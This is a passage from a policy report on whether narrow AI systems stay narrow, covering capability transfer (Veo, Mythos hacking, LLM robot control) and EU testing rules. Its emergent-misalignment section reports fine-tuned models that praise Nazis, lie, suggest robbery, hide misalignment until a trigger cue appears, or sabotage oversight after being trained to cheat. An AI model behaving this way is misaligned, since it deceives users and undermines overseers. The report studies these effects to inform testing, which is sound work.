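The brief describes its findings as preliminary and draws on conversations with experts, and many of its claims are about what agents "may" do. It is therefore better evidence of what worries developers than of how often these things happen. Still, the Forum's members build the general models, so they are describing a risk from their own products.

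The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together. Testers should check whether an agent can choose a tool, carry out a long task with it and rebuild something a developer withheld. Monitoring would also have to change, because warning signs may be spread across many tool calls and pieces of code, with nothing suspicious in any one message.

Nobody could test every combination, since the 57 tools in the risk index alone make 1,596 possible pairs, before counting longer chains or different agents. A sensible tester would start with the tools rated red and the agents best at using software. The developer of a general agent is better placed to do this than a university laboratory that has released one model. If the developer's model falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, the developer already has to assess biological risks. But an expert can chain the tools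 together without an agent, and then no company has a particular reason to have tested the combination.

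## How a system built for one task comes to do others

The biological tools that RAND's index rates red are worrying because of the tasks their developers built them for. Other systems can do things their developers never planned. Players of AI Dungeon, for example, found they could use the fantasy game to discuss any topic. In such cases, training may have taught the model more than the product needs, skill in one field may have carried over to a related one, or someone may have connected the model to new tools. Decent evidence supports all three explanations, but in some of the best-known cases it is unclear whether the ability was new or just hadn't been tested before.

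### A video generator that solves mazes

Veo 3, which Google DeepMind released in July 2025, generates short videos from a written prompt and, optionally, a starting picture. The product only needs to make convincing clips, but video models learn by continuing videos from a huge collection taken from the web, and a lot of other knowledge helps with this. For instance, a model can better continue a clip of a ball rolling behind a sofa if it can predict where the ball will come out.

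In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Veo had picked up general visual skills, much as language models learned to translate and summarise by predicting text. They gave Veo a picture as the first frame and a written description of the task, then checked the eight-second video it produced. In the maze task, a red circle had to slide along the white path to a green circle without crossing a wall.

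They analysed 18,384 videos. They made 12 videos for each of 62 tasks, such as removing blur, showing which objects float and fitting shapes into holes, and judged the results themselves. They took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, which is a lenient standard, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. They measured seven tasks more systematically. The table shows Veo 3's best result in ten attempts for four of these.

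| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Find the edges in 50 photographs (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Outline every object in 50 easy pictures (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Pick out all the animals in a picture and line them up | Up to 93% | Veo 2 did about as well as chance |
| Solve a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

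Allowing ten attempts makes the model look better than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on about one in seven attempts would solve 78% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78).

Veo 3 could complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but when the object was rotated or reflected it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or how to get a sofa through a small door. Wiedemer and colleagues consider all their results a lower bound on the model's abilities, because its scores depended so much on how the prompt was worded. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns.

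The online service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solutions probably came from that language model. They found that a separate Google language model could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so the video model probably solved those itself.

Follow-up work has extended the approach. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a study in which video generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) extends the claim, as its title indicates, to learning from material in the prompt. It also cites MentisOculi, a study Wiedemer co-wrote on the limits of reasoning with mental imagery.

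### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the main reason for offering the model only to selected partners. The card describes the training data in broad terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

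According to ypyl's summary in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, rather than to targeted training. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, similarly links the skill to the model's reasoning.

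It is plausible that a system built for programming could also hack, because the two tasks overlap so much. Fixing a bug and finding a security flaw both require working out what the code does rather than what its author intended. Exploiting the flaw can take many attempts, each adjusted after the last one failed, and a coding agent works the same way when it tries to get a broken program to run.

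Still, this is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't check whether its private datasets contain hacking exercises. They can see, however, that the model's general ability rose at the same time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump on an index that combines many kinds of benchmark. If the title is right, Anthropic gained about six months on the usual pace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, puts the model about seven months ahead of trend in hacking. The two estimates use different baselines, so their similarity may be partly coincidence. But if Anthropic had trained the model specifically to hack, its hacking would probably be much further ahead of trend than its other abilities.

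Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. The seven-month lead has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up in its own tests, in a field where models were already improving rapidly.

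The evidence of a jump in *finding* flaws is much weaker. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Epoch AI also cites the start-up AISLE, which says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

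### Language models at the controls of a robot

A model can also become useful for new tasks without changing, if someone connects it to new equipment. A language model that writes good code can in principle operate any machine that accepts code.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in November with a simulated robot that had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and putting a box on a shelf. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

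The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra made no mistakes on the piano, the abacus or a task of fitting parts onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

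The type of control makes a large difference to how well a model operates a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues had models operate several robots in different ways. Models could set the forces in the joints directly, write a control program, or give high-level commands to a *pretrained policy*, a separate neural network already trained to move the robot. When models directed a robot arm one small movement at a time, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained policy, although the policy usually did even better on its own.

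The 61 successes may not be due entirely to coding skill carrying over to robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that the better coders were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher at robot control than its coding scores predicted, which means its odds of outscoring a rival were about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes developers have been fine-tuning their models for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

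The weaker results from July may therefore be better evidence of transfer. Berman and colleagues report that on a good run, a chat model "with no robotics training" could, for example, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

### New abilities and untested ones

When a tester discovers that a model can do something unexpected, the model may have transferred a skill from other tasks. It may also have learned the task directly from examples in its training data, or it may have had the ability for years before anyone found the right prompt.

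It can be hard to tell whether a model like Veo has already seen a task in training. Wiedemer and colleagues call a result zero-shot when the model is given an instruction instead of being fine-tuned for the task. The model may still have seen the task, since a web-scale collection of videos could easily include people solving mazes. They also found that Veo outlined objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 compared with 0.66), which suggests that it relied on something quite specific in its training data, possibly the many videos that use green screens.

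Testing a model on tasks that did not exist when it was trained is the cleanest way to rule out memory. OpenAI added two new hacking benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra because the model might have learned about the older flaws during training. For the same reason, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game in which a model must keep a ball in the air. All the models played badly when they controlled the flippers directly, but newer Claude models generally did better than older ones when they could write a control program. This is modest evidence that newer models are better at working out something new.

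ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives stronger evidence. Astra worked out the rules of the benchmark's unfamiliar games without instructions, wrote them down in its own shorthand, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

To find out whether an ability is new, testers also need to give the older model the same prompts, number of attempts and budget. That comparison is missing for Mythos's flaw-finding. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed source saying that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, while existing models needed more detailed instructions. If so, part of the change was that people needed less skill to use an existing ability. This still matters for safety, because many more people can write a simple prompt than a complicated one.

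A small hint can make a similar difference. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a robot test in which a general model recognised a cooking pot but held it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told the model to grip the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

Testers need to know which explanation is right. If an ability was merely untested, more thorough testing of the current model would find it. If it came from transfer, the next version may gain further abilities even if the developer adds no relevant data, so testers can't rely on a list of what the developer trained the model to do.

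### Training that did not carry over

Specialised skill often doesn't transfer to new settings. Huxiu's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), an article on the Chinese robotics industry, reports that leading robot-control models succeed more than 97% of the time on benchmarks with fixed scenes. On other benchmarks with changed scenes, one model scored 47.4 and another succeeded 53.9% of the time. The article attributes the drop to poor generalisation. The second group of benchmarks may be harder, so these figures don't show exactly how much skill was lost. Still, a model that had learned to handle objects in general should not have done so much worse.

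Game engines are a more extreme case. A chess engine receives a position and returns a move, so a user cannot ask it for anything else. The argument that such programs stay narrow is based mostly on how they work, and there is little experimental evidence either way. A developer could perhaps reuse part of one in a program for another game, but that would take more training and produce a different system that needed its own tests.

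General models also have gaps in their abilities. The robots that played the piano perfectly could not load a washing machine, and Veo could recolour an object but not rotate it correctly. A tester who finds one surprising ability therefore can't assume that the model has all the related abilities.

### What predicts spread

The evidence is strongest for open-ended inputs and outputs, because researchers have kept the model the same and changed only the controls. Berman and colleagues found that the same model could look weak or strong depending on how they connected it to a robot. A closed interface can keep a capable model from doing anything outside its job, as long as users can't get around it, but an open one doesn't give a model skills it lacks.

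A general base model is also a fairly good predictor. AI Dungeon is one example, and the correlation between coding and robot control also supports this. However, a correlation across 21 models can't show that coding skill caused the robot skill, since the developers with the most money may be better at training for both. Gains in coding were also a poor guide to how much some models improved at robot control. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the rating rose by 317 points.

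Varied training data is the most intuitive predictor, but it has the weakest direct evidence here. Veo learned from a huge range of videos and can do many visual tasks, while robot-control models trained on fewer situations struggle in new scenes. But these models also differ in size, design and training compute. None of these studies ran a proper experiment, which would train two otherwise identical models on the same amount of data, one with varied material and one without. Removing viruses from Evo 2's training data is only a partial substitute, because it changed which data the model saw more than how varied the data was.

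These predictors can still help a tester decide where to look first. A transcriber trained from scratch on recordings that can only write down what it hears has at most one of them, varied data. A transcriber built from a language model has at least the general base, and may also have an open interface if it follows spoken instructions.

### What a tester could do

A tester can try tasks outside the system's stated purpose, starting with those that use the same skills. These would include hacking for a model that writes code and designing toxic molecules for one that designs drugs, such as MegaSyn. The tester should also list what the model could control if someone connected it to other software or machines.

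One quick attempt per task isn't enough. In the pinball-like game, older and newer models did about equally well on their first try. Most of the improvement appeared in later attempts, so a tester who allowed only one try would have missed it.

How much a failure shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, 12 independent attempts will all fail about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). It takes 29 attempts to bring that below 5%. Varying the prompts matters at least as much, because wording alone changed Veo's score by up to 64 percentage points.

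The base model needs testing as well as the product. If a company puts a filter or a fixed set of functions around a general model, tests of the product show only what gets through while those restrictions hold. Anthropic ran some of its risk tests for Mythos on a "helpful only" version without safeguards, and OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking without the safeguards it uses in production. A company that builds on someone else's model may not have access to such a version, so it would need the original developer's results or help.

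Testing only the base model would miss the abilities that other components add. The video model Veo probably could not have solved the Sudoku puzzles without the language model that rewrote the prompts, and a chat model can't move a robot until someone connects it to the robot's controls. The tester should repeat the most worrying tasks on the finished product, with every tool its users will have.

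## When narrow training changes behaviour in general

Hacking and controlling a robot are abilities. Researchers use a separate term, *propensities*, for how a model tends to behave. Most chatbots could describe a bank robbery, for example, but few would suggest one to a user who needs money. Propensities can change while abilities stay the same. The models that researchers trained to sound warm gave more unsafe medical advice but scored about as well as before on standard tests.

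Since 2025, a series of experiments has found that fine-tuning a model for one job can also change how it behaves on subjects the training never covered, which the developer might not expect.

### The insecure code experiment

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws.

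The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when people asked it about other things, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. ("Emergent" has nothing to do with the size of the model here.)

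They also trained two control groups:

- **Secure:** the same requests, answered with secure code.
- **Educational:** the same insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course.

Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The educational group is more informative because its models learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant can write insecure code for a teacher without bad intentions, but probably has some if it gives that code to an unsuspecting user.

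The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is fairer, but it is still not a rate for everyday conversations.

Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found this with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

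### Differences between models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment with 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three more became misaligned once. When trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, perhaps because many of the test questions were also about harm and safety. Larger models were more strongly affected in both experiments.

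Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score for each behaviour is:

Δ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*₂ is the rate afterwards. If a model gave deceptive answers 20% of the time before and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. The table gives the averages.

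| Model | Change in behaviour (Δ) | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion parameters | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 |

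The table shows no clear link with size, and a fairly small model did worst. This doesn't quite contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose two consistent cases were much larger than any model in the table. But a company can't assume that a small model is safe to fine-tune. It is also unclear whether the last model in the table is resistant, because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, their training method changed only part of its unusual design. They also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

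### Why the behaviour spreads

One explanation is that the model learns a character rather than a task. Wang and colleagues looked for one inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared this activity before and after fine-tuning and found one feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. They named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

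On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and those characters have other bad habits. This would also explain the result for the educational control group, since a well-meaning teacher might write the same flawed code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

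A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money, or to give bad answers in general. Both fit the training examples equally well, because all the examples are about money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues showed the general solution is much easier to learn, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. If so, developers should expect some bad behaviour to spread beyond the training topic unless something in the training prevents it.

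Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the size of the model's adjustments changed during training. They wanted a run that learned the bad financial advice at least as well as another but behaved better on everything else. They found no meaningful difference between the runs. But they tested only one model and one dataset, so another method might still work.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the layer of each model that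 gave the best result, but the pattern held across many layers.

The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. It is hard to see why the format would make a difference if the model had simply become evil.

These explanations may be compatible, since a model could learn a bad character that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data. But persona features may not explain every case. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, suspect that other causes can produce similar results. They fine-tuned a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are harmless, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned. Another study had reported 4.01% after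 training on flawed code. Gupta and colleagues say such results alone can't distinguish a persona from a general weakening of safety training or a loss of ability. The result also means that removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment.

### Preventing it, or only hiding it

The simplest precaution is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in the affected runs on insecure code, models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers the intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Stopping early worked much less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the models had learned half of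 the task.

Developers can also retrain a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to almost nothing with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in another model, after just 40 examples of good financial advice. But they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This shows how easily a superficial feature of the data can mislead researchers, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data.

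In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the flawed training examples, then removes it when people use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so the model has less to learn about how to behave without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this suppresses the bad behaviour by default, but that telling the model "You write insecure code" brings some of it back.

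*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several other defences that work during training. Most reduced the spread, but some also stopped the model from learning the intended task properly. Mixing in ordinary examples avoided that problem, though too many made the answers less coherent. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing in a model's reports about itself worked better than ordinary examples or inoculation for GPT-4.1. That experiment used the harmless aesthetic preferences, so the result may not carry over to worse data.

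Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such precautions remove the problem or only hide it. They asked the usual test questions, then repeated them with cues from the training data. For instance, they asked models trained on insecure code to give their answers as Python strings.

| Model and training | Harmful answers to the usual questions | Harmful answers with cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|
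| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

The educational group had seemed safe in the original experiment. The last row qualifies that result, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time with the educational cue, so the result mostly holds for that model.

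Retraining on good conversations left very little misalignment, even with the cues. Mixing good and bad data gave more misleading results, because the model in the first row would pass a standard test and then give harmful answers to more than a fifth of questions asked in a format programmers might well use.

### How much this applies to ordinary fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use deliberately flawed data, often consisting entirely of bad answers. The high rates above are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital supplier fine-tuned a model on carefully checked records.

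Some evidence comes from more realistic data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers people had posted on a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused it to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training, so at least one large developer has tried to prevent the problem in practice.

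The measurements are also fairly rough. Other AI models usually judge the answers, and when Li and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings, the correlation was only 0.60. The evidence is good enough to justify testing a fine-tuned model on subjects outside its fine-tuning, but not to predict how often a particular product will misbehave.

### How little training it takes

Rao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, misaligned with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Each example could be at most 2,048 tokens long, so one pass through the data used no more than 12.3 million tokens. The EU's compute formula gives:

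6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (12.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is an upper limit, since many examples were probably shorter and the method adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

When a model's size is unchanged, the EU's one-third rule can be applied by comparing token counts. The fine-tuning run would exceed the cut-off only if the original developer had used fewer than 37 million tokens, an implausibly small number for a model of this kind. If the developer had used 3.3 trillion, as the developer of one of the European Commission's reference models did, the run would be about 1/270,000 of the original training. The run would also need about 32,000 times as much compute to reach 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the lower of the two substitute cut-offs used when the original compute is unknown.

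Lowering the cut-off would not solve this problem. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets were about the same size, so any rule based on the amount of training would treat the harmless model and the misaligned one alike. And unless the original model had systemic risk, the company's new duties would mostly be paperwork and would not include testing how the model behaves.

### Comparing a model before and after

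In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring what a modification has changed, and consider two methods.

The first method compares capability profiles, using the same four cognitive domains as the centre's test of generality. The tester takes the difference in each domain, ignores whether it is a gain or a loss, and adds the differences up. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 4 and 4 before fine-tuning and 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 4 afterwards. The distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0. The tester could instead use only the largest difference, here 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it takes every domain into account and can keep track of a series of small changes in the same direction.

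The second method compares the two models' answers to each question in a multiple-choice test. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*)

For example, suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer 90% of the time. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). The expected agreement is 65.3%, and CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71. A score of 1 would mean nothing had changed. The full CAPA calculation also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

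Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their broad abilities, and because the result depends less on the choice of questions. They set no threshold for either method and regard choosing one as a policy decision.

Capability profiles would detect a modification that made a model much better at reasoning, even if it took little compute. They would probably miss most emergent misalignment. In six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, average ability changed by less than two percentage points, but behaviour changed substantially in four of those six. The study's three ability tests are not the ones the centre proposes, but the centre's reasoning tests are unlikely to reveal a new willingness to deceive people.

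Comparing individual answers could work better with the right questions. Dubiński and colleagues note that the original misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a comparison on that test should show a change. But the model trained on poisonous fish recipes did as well on it as the unmodified GPT-4o. A multiple-choice test also can't show what a model would say to a user who is bored or short of money unless it includes a question about that situation.

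Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the gap, writing that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile in future work. The eight scores that Domingues and colleagues use are close to such a profile. A single overall rate would be a poor substitute. Averaged over their eight models, training on insecure code produced no harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, yet the discrimination score rose by 0.18.

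A profile based on ordinary questions would still miss misalignment that appears only with certain cues. The company that did the fine-tuning is well placed to look for this misalignment because it has the training data and can use the same formats and phrases in its test questions. If it has access to the model's internal activity, it could also look for warning signs there. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no harmful answers in their tests.

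## Whether narrow systems should face lighter scrutiny

Testing every narrow product as if it were general would be very expensive, so there is an obvious appeal in giving narrow systems less scrutiny. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. A narrow system can do only a few things.
2. Testers can list those things and test each one.
3. Little risk is left over after that.
4. Scrutiny costs money and experts' time.
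5. So narrow systems should get less of it.

### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues find it absurd that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on a patient's eye. The comparison supports strict rules for general systems better than it supports light rules for specialised ones, because eye surgeons may operate only after years of extra training and examinations in their field.

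Their engineering argument is stronger. Software engineers usually divide a complex system into modules that each do one job, which lets them test every module separately and sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct. They can also give each module only the access it needs, a principle called *least privilege*. A transcriber needs recordings and somewhere to put the text, but not the internet, the user's files or the camera. If it fails or a hacker takes it over, the damage is mostly limited to what it could reach.

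El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that large models trained on varied data are harder to secure. More parameters give an attacker more room to corrupt the training undetected, and a longer input gives more room for a jailbreak. But they define a specialised system by the functions it offers users, so it can still have trillions of parameters. Small models are therefore easier to secure, whether or not they are specialised.

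Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for specialised systems because they expect such systems to perform better. A system that devotes limited resources to one task should outperform one that divides them among many. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at each if the tasks compete for the same parameters. They give AlphaFold as the standard example, and doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry could match it on proteins. For important uses such as medicine, they recommend building the best available specialised systems and combining them where necessary.

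That argument is about performance and contains little about testing. It matters here mainly because of incentives. If specialised systems are better at important tasks, a rule that makes them more expensive to release than general systems would push developers towards general systems that do those tasks less well.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, comes closest to making the full argument for lighter scrutiny of narrow systems. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) argues that tools built for specific problems can deliver almost all the benefits people want from AI, including safer roads and better cancer diagnosis. It proposes setting strict standards for the most powerful general systems while sparing relatively low-risk or narrow systems from onerous requirements.

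### Whether a narrow product contains a narrow model

The assumption that a narrow system can do only a few things is weakest when the developer needed a broad model to build it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports experiments on an artificial task in which some skills depended on others. A network sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn one narrow skill, because learning the easier skills first from the broader data made learning much faster.

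A developer could try to remove the other skills afterwards by *pruning*, or deleting parts of the network. But in the same experiments, a skill often wasn't confined to parts that could be cleanly removed. Even so, pruning could still work better than distillation for moving a skill into a smaller model.

Stein's paradox, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss, offers a statistical reason to train broadly as well. Under the usual assumptions, when estimating three or more quantities, a method that uses all the data together has a lower expected total error than one that estimates each quantity from its own data, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the combined method may need much more computing and that pooled data gives attackers more opportunities. Those are fair points, but a company that wants the most accurate product may well accept both drawbacks.

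Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialisation, but their proposal raises a further difficulty for this premise. The AI they hope for would be specialised at any given moment but could learn new tasks very quickly, and they would measure it by how fast it learns them. They also think testing skills one by one is hopeless because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. A tester could list what such a system does today, but the list might soon be out of date.

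Supporters of lighter scrutiny can reply that a product's restrictions matter more than what the model inside it could do. This is reasonable if the restrictions work. A tool that can only transcribe speech gives users no way to ask for anything else, whatever its developer trained it on. AI Dungeon also had only one function, but it accepted any text. The premise that a product is narrow therefore holds for systems trained from scratch on one job and for products whose restrictions a tester has tried and failed to get around. For other products, someone still has to establish that it is true.

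### Whether testers can list everything

Narrow systems are easier to test because a fixed task has right answers to compare with. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, points out that testers can also measure bias as a difference in error rates and correct it. For example, a police force can check whether a program that reads number plates makes more mistakes at night or with foreign plates.

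However, some systems with a single function are also hard to test in this way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that recommending content, drafting emails and translating are all extremely hard to specify, for two reasons:

- **Complexity:** a complete formal specification would be a program that decides whether any other program does the job correctly. For many tasks, researchers suspect that even the shortest such program would run to more than a million lines.
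- **Disagreement:** people don't agree on what the right result is. Content moderation is the clearest case, since users disagree about which posts should come down.

They suggest that society should then specify how to make the decision. They compare this with criminal punishment, where nobody has written down the correct sentence for every offence, but constitutions and laws establish who decides and how. Their software example is WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food that gives donors, recipients and volunteers a say in how it chooses who gets the food.

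This may make the choice more legitimate, but it doesn't help a tester estimate how often the system will go wrong. A more practical reply is that testing doesn't require a complete specification. Translators can mark a few thousand sentences of a program's output and find most of its common errors, even if they disagree about style. A general model that translates needs the same test and many others, so the narrow system is still easier to test, though it can't be tested fully.

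Even a complete list of functions can leave out important conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that safety evaluation must reflect how people deploy a system, because new tools or instructions can change what it can do. A model may also succeed at a task that is new to the user but very similar to its training material, yet fail when conditions change. Testing the number-plate reader on clear photographs would provide little evidence of how it performs in heavy rain.

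### What remains after the tests

The third premise, that little risk is left over, is the weakest. If a system can do *n* things, its expected harm is the chance of each kind of harm multiplied by its size, added up:

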